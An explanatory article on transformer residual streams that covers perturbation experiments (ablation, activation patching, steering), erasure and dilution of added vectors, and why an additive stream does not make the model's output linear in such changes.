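# Additive residual streams in transformers and the linear approximation of how mid-layer changes reach the output

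## Transformers, the residual stream and what a perturbation is

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every token that might come next. Each of its many layers adds its result to a running vector, called the residual stream, instead of replacing that vector. Much of the vocabulary for describing the residual stream comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study by the AI company Anthropic of very small transformers. The study is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks.

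Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a change made in a middle layer has a direct path to the output. Researchers use this to predict how such a change will affect the model's output, often with a linear formula. The accuracy of the prediction depends on what the later layers compute from the changed stream.

### One token's path through the model

Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a competent model continues with "Rome". The last token, "in", enters the model as a number that identifies it in a fixed vocabulary. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) gives a vocabulary of 32,000 entries for Meta's Llama 2 models. A table called the embedding turns this number into a vector, which has from hundreds of entries in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that position. Every other position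 has its own stream, which starts from the token there.

The streams then go through a series of blocks. A block is one attention layer followed by one MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron", also called a feed-forward layer). Around each layer runs a skip connection, a route that carries the layer's input past it unchanged, and the model adds the layer's output to what the skip connection carries. If we count attention and MLP layers separately, as *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) does, the rule is

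$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

where $h_l$ is the stream as it arrives at layer $l$ and $f_l$ is everything the layer computes from it, normalisation included. For an attention layer, $h_l$ has to stand for the streams at all positions together, since attention combines them. Applying the rule over and over gives the final stream as a plain sum, the embedding plus the output of every layer:

$$h_L = h_0 + f_0(h_0) + f_1(h_1) + \dots + f_{L-1}(h_{L-1})$$

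Many papers, but not all, use "layer" to mean a whole block, so "layer 20" in one paper may be twice as deep as "layer 20" in another.

After the last layer, the model normalises the final stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, $z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)$. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit changes no probability, while a lead of 2 for "Rome" over "Paris" makes "Rome" about 7.4 times as likely. Experimenters therefore tend to measure the gap between two logits. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind study of the effects of disabling parts of a 7-billion-parameter model, instead subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary from the logit of the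 most likely token.

### What the layers compute

Attention is the only part of the model in which information passes from one position to another. Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each position $t$, a head first computes a set of weights $A_{t,s}$, the attention pattern, which fixes how much it takes from each position $s$. The weights come from comparing a "query" vector computed at $t$ with a "key" vector computed at $s$, and a softmax makes them sum to 1. A causal mask sets the weight of all later positions to zero, so information travels only forward through the text. The head also multiplies the normalised stream $x_s$ at each position by a matrix $W_V$ to get a value vector. It averages the value vectors by the pattern and multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$:

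$$\text{output at } t = W_O \sum_s A_{t,s}\, W_V x_s$$

In the example, a head at "in" might give most of its weight to "Colosseum" and bring over information from that position's stream. Programmers usually stack the heads and write the layer as one large multiplication. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding the outputs, so one can treat each head as a separate addition to the stream.

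An MLP layer processes each position separately. It typically has four neurons for every entry of the stream. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the normalised stream's entries, passes it through an activation function, and multiplies the result by its own output vector. The layer adds up the resulting vectors to produce its output. The simplest common activation function is ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, which sets negative inputs to zero. Current models mostly use SwiGLU (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, 2026), in which each neuron takes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth curve, and multiplies the result by the other, so the curve's output acts as a gate on the second sum.

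Normalisation rescales a vector by its own size. RMSNorm, now the usual kind, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries first. RMSNorm turns (3, 4) and (6, 8) into the same vector, roughly (0.85, 1.13). The model then usually multiplies each entry by its own learned scale. These scales can be folded into the next matrix without changing what the model computes.

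Whether a transformer fits the update rule above depends on where it normalises. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three arrangements, writing $x$ for the stream and "Module" for an attention or MLP layer. The original transformer of 2017 normalised the sum, $\mathrm{Norm}(x + \mathrm{Module}(x))$, which does not fit the rule because it rescaled the stream itself after every layer. GPT-2 and the Llama models normalise only the layer's input, $x + \mathrm{Module}(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$, with one more normalisation just before the unembedding, so the skip connections carry the stream unchanged. Some newer models also normalise the layer's output, $x + \mathrm{Norm}(\mathrm{Module}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)))$; *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 among them. This arrangement still fits the rule, since the second normalisation acts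 on the layer's output before the addition and can count as part of $f_l$.

Some of the largest recent open-weight models do not use a plain sum for the residual stream. In *Attention Residuals*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that adding every layer's output with a fixed weight of 1 lets the stream grow with depth and dilutes each layer's contribution. They replace the fixed weights with learned ones that vary with the input. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses their design, according to Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that keeps several parallel streams and mixes them at each layer with a matrix that depends on the input. A vector added to one of those streams still carries forward, but in proportions that vary with the text. The discussion below assumes the plain sum.

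### Perturbations

A perturbation is a vector $v$ that an experimenter adds to the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, so that $h_l$ becomes $h_l + v$ there; removing something from the stream is the same operation with the sign reversed. The rest of the model then runs as usual. The question is what happens to the logits, both at the position of the change and at the later ones. (Earlier positions cannot change at all, because of the causal mask.)

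Three standard experiments in interpretability are perturbations in this sense. Suppose a head adds $a = (2, -1)$ to a stream with two entries on some prompt.

Ablation removes a component's output. Setting the output to zero is equivalent to adding $v = -a = (-2, 1)$ just after the layer. Many researchers prefer to replace the output with its average over a dataset, because zero has no special meaning for an activation (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). With an average of (0.5, 0), the perturbation is (−1.5, 1). One can also ablate a direction by adding $v = -(u \cdot h_l)\,u$, where $u$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction. This removes the part of the stream that lies along $u$.

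Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda describe running the model on "The Louvre is in", saving activations such as the MLP outputs, and then running it on "The Colosseum is in" with one of those outputs overwritten by the saved one. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the overwritten output is related to which landmark the text mentions. Features that the two prompts share, such as the language or that a place name comes next, stay fixed. In the notation of *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), patching changes $a$ to $a' = a + \delta$, so the perturbation $\delta$ is the difference between the activations in the two runs. If the head's output is (2, −1) on the original prompt and (−1, 3) on the other, then $\delta$ is (−3, 4). Patching the entire stream at some layer and position works the same way but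 with a larger $\delta$, since it replaces everything that the earlier layers have accumulated there.

Steering adds a vector to the stream to change what the model does. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes the usual method, which builds the vector from differences between activations under contrasting conditions (friendly and hostile text, for example) and adds it while the model runs. The experimenter multiplies the vector by a chosen strength, and the method doesn't tie its size to values that the model produces by itself. A steering vector is the same for every prompt, whereas in ablation and patching $v$ depends on the prompt because it is the difference between the target value and the current activation.

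Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that some authors also use "activation patching" for ablation, and others use it for changes closer to steering.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

The total effect of a perturbation is the logits of the perturbed run minus those of the original run. The direct effect is the part due to $v$ alone, with the output of every later layer held at its original value. Skip connections carry $v$ to the final stream. The indirect effect is the part due to the later layers, whose outputs change because their input has changed.

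In a toy model, the stream is a single number, 2, and the one remaining layer computes $f(h) = h^2/10$. The layer adds 0.4, so the final stream is 2.4. If we add 1 to the stream before this layer, the stream becomes 3, the layer adds 0.9, and the final stream is 3.9. The total effect is 1.5, made up of a direct effect of 1 from the addition itself and an indirect effect of 0.5 from the change in the layer's output.

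*Successor Heads* (2023) measures each effect of ablating a head in a real model by replacing the head's output. For the total effect, it replaces the output and recomputes all later layers. For the direct effect, it keeps the original run and replaces the head's output only in the final stream. For the indirect effect, it ablates the head, recomputes the later layers, and then restores the head's original output in the final stream.

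The direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total effect only if the final normalisation's divisor stays fixed. McGrath and colleagues fix it at its value in the original run, which makes the logits a linear function of the layer outputs. If the model recomputes the divisor, each part of the change alters the scale applied to the other, so the sum of the two effects differs from the total.

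Skip connections carry information only within a position. A perturbation can therefore have a direct effect only on the logits at its own position. Any effect on later positions is indirect and passes through at least one attention head.

### Additive, linear, affine, first-order

Discussions of the residual stream use these words almost interchangeably, and they mean different things.

| Word | Meaning | Example |
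|---|---|---|
| Additive | The result is a sum of parts, however each part came about | 2 + 0.4 = 2.4, where the 0.4 came from squaring |
| Linear | Scaling the input scales the output, and the output for a sum of inputs is the sum of their outputs | 3h gives 6 for h = 2 and 12 for h = 4 |
| Affine | Linear plus a constant | 3h + 1 gives 7 for h = 2 and 13 for h = 4, not 14 |
| First-order | The change that the slope at one point predicts | h + h²/10 has slope 1.4 at h = 2, so adding 1 should add 1.4; it adds 1.5 |

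The update rule is additive, but $f_l$ can be arbitrarily nonlinear. Multiplication by $W_U$ is linear. An attention head becomes affine once we fix its pattern and the normalisation factor at their values on a given prompt, with a constant that comes from the layer's bias terms. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) uses this to split a logit into contributions from individual tokens. The difference between linear and affine does not matter for perturbations, because the constant cancels when we subtract the original run from the perturbed one.

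A first-order approximation exists for any smooth function, so its existence does not show how large a perturbation can be before the approximation becomes inaccurate. In the one-number model, the error is 0.1 when $v$ is 1. When $v$ is 3, the approximation predicts a change of 4.2 but the true change is 5.1, so tripling the perturbation makes the error nine times as large, at 0.9. For a real transformer, the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, replaces the slope.

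### Why researchers want a shortcut

Running the model with a perturbation gives its total effect exactly, but each perturbation needs its own run. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, note that patching $N$ components one at a time takes $N$ separate interventions for every prompt, and a layer of the larger models they study has tens of thousands of neurons. *AtP* (2024) reports billions of candidate components in the most advanced models. Attribution patching, a first-order estimate of the same effects, needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives of an output score with respect to all activations at once. These passes cover every component for a pair of prompts, though Zhang and colleagues warn that the estimates can be far off.

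In steering, $v$ can point in any direction at any strength, so we cannot measure the effect of every $v$, even in principle. A single matrix from the stream at layer $l$ to the logits would give a prediction for any $v$ with one multiplication.

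## Why a vector written at one layer is still present in later layers

In the sum that makes up the residual stream, every layer's output has a weight of exactly 1, whether we stop at the last layer or at some earlier layer $m$. Now suppose an experimenter adds $v$ at layer $l$. Subtracting the original run from the perturbed one (marked with a prime) gives

$$h'_m - h_m = v + \sum_{k=l}^{m-1}\left[f_k(h'_k) - f_k(h_k)\right]$$

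Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a vector $v$ added at one layer keeps a weight of exactly 1 to the end, whatever the later layers compute. Later layers can offset it only if their outputs change by something that contains a negative multiple of $v$.

Models also produce vectors that persist in this way. At a few token positions, a few entries of the stream, known as massive activations, are orders of magnitude larger than the others. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 layers, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces them to layer 4, an early MLP layer. The layers in the middle typically add amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller to those entries, so the large values stay almost constant until layer 62, another MLP layer, adds values of about the same size and opposite sign. Skip connections carry the large values between layers. *Understanding the Importance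 of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that when these connections were removed, massive activations still appeared in early layers but largely failed to spread to later ones.

### Virtual weights and limited room

Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and layers communicate by adding vectors to it and reading from it. A layer reads by multiplying the stream by an input matrix $W_I$ and writes by multiplying its internal result by an output matrix $W_O$. Since the stream carries the written vector unchanged, the product

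$$W_I^{\text{later}}\, W_O^{\text{earlier}}$$

gives the strength of the direct connection between two layers, however many others lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights, because the model never stores them as such.

Suppose a neuron has the output vector (1, 2) and a neuron ten layers later has the input vector (2, 1). The virtual weight between them is 2·1 + 1·2 = 4, so each unit of activation in the earlier neuron raises the later neuron's input by 4. If the later neuron's input vector is (2, −1) instead, the virtual weight is 0 and the neuron does not respond. (Normalisation multiplies all of these values by a factor that varies with the text, which Elhage and colleagues leave out.)

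Different pairs of attention heads can pass information through separate subspaces of the residual stream without affecting each other, because a head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model has thousands. But the stream does not have enough dimensions for every component to have its own. Halfway through a model with 50 blocks, the earlier MLP layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later ones have as many again. Their vectors have to overlap, which produces virtual weights that serve no purpose.

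In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-block transformer with 256 stream dimensions and no normalisation. They replaced the MLP neurons with more interpretable features and multiplied out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits. This turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

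Turner, Wu and Batson give the example of the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the model has to predict the final "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to the logits is for a different ending, "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. They call this an interference weight, meaning a connection through the stream that is irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. It does little damage because other paths through the model outweigh it. They estimate that it changes the output probabilities about a thousand times less than the most influential weights from "IN" do.

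Many other weights also have little effect. Removing the least effective 70% raised the model's loss by only about 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction error), from roughly 3.3. Removing the same number by size alone raised it much more. A large virtual weight shows that a later component would respond to a vector, but that response may rarely affect the output.

### Present, readable, used

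Saying that a vector "persists" can mean that it is still a term in the sum, that a later layer could read it out, or that a later layer uses it. Suppose a head adds (3, 0) to the stream on one prompt and (−3, 0) on another, while the rest of the stream sums to (1, 2) on both. The stream is then (4, 2) or (−2, 2), and a later layer that reads the first entry can distinguish the two prompts.

If a layer in between adds the negative of whatever the head wrote, the stream is (1, 2) on both prompts. The head's output is still a term in the sum, but no later layer can recover it from the stream at this position. Without that layer, later layers can still recover the head's output, but a layer whose neurons all have the input vector (0, 1) receives 2 on both prompts, if we ignore normalisation, so it does not use the head's output.

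The architecture guarantees only that the vector remains a term in the sum. Researchers have to examine the stream to find out whether the vector is readable, for example by training a simple classifier on the stream. Testing whether the model uses the vector requires changing it and rerunning the later layers.

Later layers can depend on a vector that carries little information about the text. According to *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), setting even the largest few massive activations to zero makes a model collapse. Yet these activations behave like constants that are independent of the input.

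### Erasure

A later layer can erase a vector by reading it and adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in the weights of trained models. Some MLP neurons have output vectors that point almost opposite to their input vectors, so the more of a direction they detect, the more of it they subtract. Some attention heads attend mostly to their own position and have large negative eigenvalues in the matrix $W_O W_V$. If $u$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −0.5, a head that attends only to its own position turns a component $u$ of its input into $-0.5u$ in its output. Elhage and colleagues suggested that these neurons and heads perform "memory management", clearing space for later layers, though they might also delete information only in certain contexts.

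Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the input and output vectors of all neurons in 12 models with gated MLP layers. In early and middle blocks, neurons tend to add more of what they detect. In the last few blocks, a larger share of neurons subtract it. One neuron in the last block of OLMo-7B removes the direction for "again", often where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead". In GPT-2, whose MLP layers have no gates, the neurons that subtract are mostly in earlier layers. The weights do not fully determine what a gated neuron does, because a slightly negative gate reverses its effect.

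Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, observed erasure while a model ran. They studied GELU-4L, a small language model with four blocks and a stream of 512 dimensions, on 300 samples of its training data. To measure how much of a component's output $b$ remains in a stream $a$, they used the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

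which is 1 if the stream contains $b$ in full and 0 if it has no component along $b$. For one head in the first block, the ratio rises to about 1 when the head writes and stays there through the second block. After the attention layer of the third block, it is only 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer write in the opposite direction, and together they remove a median of 90.7% of the first head's output.

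Janiak and colleagues then tested whether the six heads respond to the first head's output or would write against it regardless. They subtracted that output from the stream that the six heads use to compute their value vectors, and left everything else in place. The ratio after the third attention layer was then 0.91. They conclude that around 85% of the erasure in that layer depends on reading what the first head wrote. This is one head in one small model, but it shows that a vector can survive one block intact and almost vanish in the next. An estimate that ignores the later heads overstates the first head's effect on the logits, because they mostly cancel it.

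A later layer can erase an added vector $v$ only by changing its output in response to $v$. A layer that always adds the same vector can cancel something the model always produces, but it has no effect on a vector that an experimenter adds.

Partial erasure is common in larger models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different blocks add to the stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the additions of neighbouring blocks have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so each block partly cancels what the previous one added. Blocks further apart do not oppose each other on average. The pattern is absent at the start of training and develops during pretraining. When they scaled one block's addition to between zero and twice its normal size, the next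 block's opposition changed roughly in proportion.

They suggest that each block writes several candidate features and the next block removes the wrong ones, though they did not test this directly. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, explain the removal as a side effect of SiLU, the smooth curve in SwiGLU. SiLU is slightly negative for negative inputs (about −0.27 at −1, for example), so a neuron with a "closed" gate still multiplies its second sum by a small negative number. If the neuron's output vector points along its input vector, it subtracts a little of whatever it reads. In the ten gated models they examined, 62% to 83% of gates are closed at a typical token, and these small subtractions add up. For an average direction, the next MLP layer cancels 15% to 46% of a vector written along it.

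Two of their results count against selective rejection. In all ten models, the MLP layer opposes the previous block's vector slightly more strongly when that vector was written at a different token than when it was written at the current one. They also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually removing the negative part of the curve. The cosine they measured between neighbouring blocks rose from −0.184 to +0.021, while a control run with the normal curve ended at −0.170. The modified model predicted text less well, with a loss about 0.165 nats higher.

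The MLP layer damps vectors only on average, and it amplifies between a fifth and a third of directions. One larger model outside the main group of ten, gpt-oss-20b, does not damp the previous block's vector in this way. Still, in many current models, the next MLP layer will probably remove part of an arbitrary vector that an experimenter adds, whether or not the vector's content conflicts with the text. This is separate from self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss of a particular component.

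### Dilution

A vector $v$ can also lose influence without any layer removing it, because the rest of the stream grows. Layers read the stream only after normalisation, so how strongly $v$ appears in their input depends on its size relative to the whole stream.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks, the stream's length grows by about 4.5% per block through most of the model. At that rate, the stream becomes $1.045^{40} \approx 5.8$ times as long over 40 blocks. A vector of length 1 in a stream of length 10 falls from 10% of the stream's length to about 1.7%, although the vector itself has not changed. A neuron would then need input weights 5.8 times as large to receive the same signal.

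Part of the residual stream's growth in length comes from addition alone. If every block adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the current stream, the squared length increases by 1 each time, so the stream has length $\sqrt{L}$ after $L$ additions. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses a similar calculation with random vectors to explain why later layers need larger outputs. A layer has to write a vector of length about $\sqrt{L}$ to overwrite the sum of $L$ earlier layers' outputs.

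But this kind of growth slows with depth, and would lengthen the stream by only 1.2% from the 40th block to the 41st. Steady growth of 4.5% requires outputs that grow with the stream, as both the attention and MLP outputs do in GPT-2 XL. One possible reason is that writing new vectors slightly larger than the old ones is easier than deleting the old ones precisely. A layer receives only the rescaled stream, so to cancel an old vector exactly it would have to recover the factor by which normalisation divided it.

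*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* proves that, in models that normalise only the input of each layer and train with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the size of the final stream has an upper bound that rises exponentially with depth. The bound allows exponential growth but doesn't require it, and real models can stay far below it. *The residual growth landscape*, a survey of 43 open models with up to 4 billion parameters, reports that the stream is between 5 times (OLMo-2) and 2,747 times (Qwen3-1.7B) as long at the last layer as at the first, so no single rate of dilution applies to all models. The ratio shows no correlation with the number of parameters. For GPT-2 XL it is 510, far more than 48 blocks of steady 4.5% growth would produce, so the first and last blocks or the method of averaging must have a large effect.

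The same growth can weaken deep layers. According to *SiameseNorm* (2026), each layer receives an input of constant size while the stream grows almost exponentially, so deep layers have to learn increasingly large outputs to affect the stream noticeably. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares models of the same width and different depths, and finds that in the deeper ones, the entries of the final stream vary more and individual layers are less useful and more redundant.

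One remedy, LayerNorm scaling, divides each layer's normalised input by the square root of the layer's depth, which limits how much the outputs of deep layers grow. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) examines another remedy, adding layers to a shallow model during training, which makes the later layers contribute more to the prediction. Weak late layers can be useful for a perturbation, though, because layers that change the stream little also have less scope to alter the effect of $v$.

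### When the skip connection is not a plain sum

A written vector does not keep a weight of 1 in designs that alter the skip connection. The original transformer is one example, because it normalises the stream itself after every addition. Suppose each layer's output is as long as the stream and at right angles to it. Normalisation then multiplies everything written earlier by $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, so after ten layers a vector has about 3% of its original size.

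Hyper-connections widen the skip connection into several parallel streams. *xHC* (2026) describes three learned mappings at each layer. One combines the streams into a single input for the layer, one distributes the layer's output over the streams, and one mixes the streams with each other. With the $N$ streams as the rows of a matrix $X_l$, the update is

$$X_{l+1} = H_l X_l + p_l\, f_l(q_l X_l)$$

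where the row vector $q_l$ combines the streams, the column vector $p_l$ distributes the output, and the $N \times N$ matrix $H_l$ mixes the streams. A vector written at layer $k$ reaches the end multiplied by the product $H_{L-1} \cdots H_{k+1}$. Without restrictions on these matrices, small changes accumulate. A factor of 1.05 per layer makes a vector about seven times as large after 40 layers, and a factor of 0.95 leaves 13% of it.

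DeepSeek's *mHC* (2025) restricts the mixing matrices to prevent this, mainly because the unrestricted version made training unstable. Their entries cannot be negative, and every row and column must sum to 1. The column sums ensure that the total over all streams still contains every written vector with a weight of 1, as long as no layer erases it. But the vector does not stay in one stream. With two streams and the matrix

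$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

a vector written only to the first stream is split 0.9 to 0.1 after one layer, 0.82 to 0.18 after two, and almost evenly after twenty. How much of it a later layer receives depends on how that layer weights the streams.

Motif 3, a language model released in 2026, uses a modified version of mHC with four streams and mappings that vary from token to token (*Motif 3*, 2026). In mHC, the model computes the mixing matrices from the streams. Adding $v$ therefore changes the matrices as well as the streams they multiply, so even the path that bypasses every layer is not exactly linear in $v$. An experimenter also has to decide which streams to perturb, so *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) adapts ablation and activation patching to individual streams.

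Other designs address growth or erasure. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) uses gates to keep the size of several streams within a stable range. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), each layer updates only the stream's direction, with a step scaled to the stream's current length, so that later layers can have as much influence as early ones. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* reports that massive activations still appeared in a model with two streams, one for scratch work that layers can erase and one that they can only append to. The model makes its prediction from the append-only stream.

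## Why an additive stream does not make the whole model linear

It is tempting to conclude from the additive update rule that a perturbation has a linear effect on the logits. The argument has three premises:

1. The final stream is the sum of the embedding and every layer's output.
2. Each layer begins with a linear read, because it multiplies the stream by an input matrix.
3. The unembedding is a matrix, so the logits are a linear function of the final stream.

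Adding $v$ to the stream therefore adds $v$ to the sum and changes the logits by $W_U v$, so doubling $v$ doubles the change.

All three premises are true if we ignore normalisation, but the conclusion does not follow because it treats the other terms of the sum as constants. Every layer after the perturbation computes its output from the perturbed stream, so those terms change too, and $W_U v$ is only the direct effect. In the one-number model whose layer computes $h^2/10$, adding 1 to a stream of 2 changes the final stream by 1.5, and adding 2 changes it by 3.2 rather than the 3 that a linear effect would give.

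### Linear with respect to what?

John Hewitt objects to this argument in his note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. Researchers often cite the stream's linearity as a reason to trust their methods, and Hewitt asks what the stream is supposed to be a linear function of.

One reason is that later layers' outputs depend on the stream. Hewitt stacks the outputs of all earlier layers at one position as the columns of a matrix $\mathcal{H}$, so the stream, apart from the embedding, is $\mathcal{H}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. An experimenter who adds $v$ would like the later stream to be $\mathcal{H}\mathbf{1} + v$, or at least $\mathcal{H}\mathbf{1} + g(v)$ for some simple function $g$. Neither holds, because all the columns after the perturbation change too. Hewitt attributes this mainly to the nonlinearity in the MLP layers and normalisation, and to a lesser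 degree to attention, which brings in information from other positions.

This kind of linearity does not require skip connections. In a network without them, each layer's output replaces the previous state, so the state is still a weighted sum of all the layer outputs so far, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest. Hewitt argues that if this makes transformers "deeply linear", then every neural network is deeply linear too.

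The example shows that linearity in the layer outputs is a trivial property. Skip connections still matter for perturbations, because without them no part of an added vector would bypass the later layers. Hewitt accepts that additive updates are interesting, but considers them less powerful than linearity would be.

In any model with MLP layers or normalisation, the stream is not a linear function of the previous layer's state. This holds even if each layer starts by multiplying the stream by a matrix, because the layer can then apply any nonlinear function to the result. A layer ignores directions its input matrix cannot read, but there are no such directions if the matrix has full rank.

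Hewitt also denies that layers write linearly, but this objection depends on the architecture. An MLP layer sums its neurons' output vectors, weighted by their activations. Hewitt argues that the write is not linear in the activations because a normalisation follows the sum, and gives the layer as $\mathrm{Norm}(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x))$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function. This fits models such as Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, which normalise each layer's output. GPT-2 and the Llama models normalise only the input, so their MLP layers compute $W_2\,\sigma(W_1\,\mathrm{Norm}(x))$, and the write is exactly linear in the activations. Even then, the activations are a nonlinear function of the stream, so the argument from additivity still fails.

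Linear methods such as steering vectors and the logit lens often work to some extent, even though the whole model is nonlinear. The logit lens applies the unembedding to a middle layer's stream as though it were the final one. Hewitt suggests that skip connections may make it easier for training to find functions that use the additive flow of information, but the architecture does not guarantee that training will find them. Hewitt concludes that researchers should judge each method by its results, for example by whether steering works better than prompting.

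Elhage and colleagues are the source of the phrase "deeply linear structure", and they use it for the stream, not for the whole model, because nothing nonlinear acts on the stream between one layer's write and another's read. They contrast this with ResNets, image-recognition networks that also have skip connections but apply a nonlinear function to the stream or whenever a layer reads it. (They count normalisation as affine, up to a scale factor.)

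This structure gives rise to virtual weights. It also means that the stream has no privileged basis, so we could rotate the stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the model's behavior. Neither consequence concerns how a later layer responds to an added vector. Hewitt therefore agrees with Elhage and colleagues on the mathematics, but they disagree about what a researcher can assume when the stream is called "linear".

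### Where linearity is exact

In every transformer, the path from a token's embedding along the skip connections to the unembedding is linear, apart from the final normalisation. With $W_E$ as the embedding matrix, this path contributes $W_U W_E$ to the logits. It depends only on the current token, so it can only represent which tokens tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" often following "Barack".

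Attention-only models, which have no MLP layers, are also linear if we fix their attention patterns. Take a model with one attention layer and no normalisation, and let $e_s$ be the vector with a 1 for the token at position $s$ and 0 for all others. Multiplying out the embedding, the attention layer and the unembedding gives the logits at position $t$ as

$$z_t = W_U W_E\, e_t + \sum_h \sum_{s \le t} A^h_{t,s}\; W_U W^h_O W^h_V W_E\, e_s$$

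where $h$ runs over the heads. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, because each term corresponds to one path from an input token to the logits. A path either follows the skip connection or goes through a single head. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the matrix $W_U W^h_O W^h_V W_E$ has 2.5 billion entries. Each one gives the amount by which attending to a certain token raises or lowers the logit of another.

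Suppose a head at "in" gives an attention weight of 0.8 to "Colosseum", and its matrix has an entry of 5 from "Colosseum" to "Rome". This path then adds 4 to the logit of "Rome". If we replace "Colosseum" with "Louvre", whose entry to "Paris" is also 5, and keep the old attention pattern, the expansion predicts that the head adds 4 to the logit of "Paris".

But the head also computes its attention pattern from the tokens. If it gives "Louvre" a weight of only 0.5, it adds 2.5. Elhage and colleagues describe fixing the patterns as running the model twice. The first run records the attention patterns, and the second reuses them. Only the second run is linear in the tokens.

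With two attention layers, the expansion also contains paths through two heads, in which a later head moves what an earlier head wrote. Each such pair works like a single "virtual attention head" with the pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and the matrix $W^{h_2}_O W^{h_2}_V W^{h_1}_O W^{h_1}_V$. The model is still linear if the attention patterns are held fixed. But the second layer computes its queries and keys from a stream that includes the first layer's output, so adding $v$ between the two layers may change which positions the later heads attend to. The expansion leaves out this change.

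### Frozen linear maps

The same method extends to models with MLP layers and normalisation. Many transformer operations have the form $A(x)\,x$, where the factor $A(x)$ depends on the input $x$. RMSNorm multiplies $x$ by one over its root mean square, attention multiplies the value vectors by the attention pattern, and SiLU multiplies $x$ by the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$. If we run the model on one prompt and then hold all these factors at the values they took, only matrix multiplications and additions remain, which gives a frozen linear map for that prompt.

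Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, computes such maps for entire models as large as the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3. Golden treats the frozen factors as constants when taking derivatives, which gives a "detached Jacobian" with one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results reproduces the output embedding, the vector that the unembedding turns into logits, with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the same embeddings gave a result far from the true output.

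The error is tiny because of the way Golden builds the map, so it doesn't show that the model is nearly linear around this prompt. We can write $h^2/10$ as $(h/10)\,h$ and freeze the factor $h/10$ at 0.2, its value when $h = 2$. Multiplying 0.2 by 2 gives 0.4, exactly what the layer outputs. But if we add 1 to $h$, the frozen map predicts that the output will rise by 0.2, and it actually rises by 0.5. The true derivative, 0.4, predicts this change much better, even though multiplying it by 2 gives 0.8, twice the correct output.

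Reproducing one output also leaves the map almost entirely undetermined. In Llama 3.2 3B, an embedding has 3,072 entries, so the matrix for a single token has about 9.4 million. The reconstruction has to match only 3,072 numbers, so infinitely many matrices would work.

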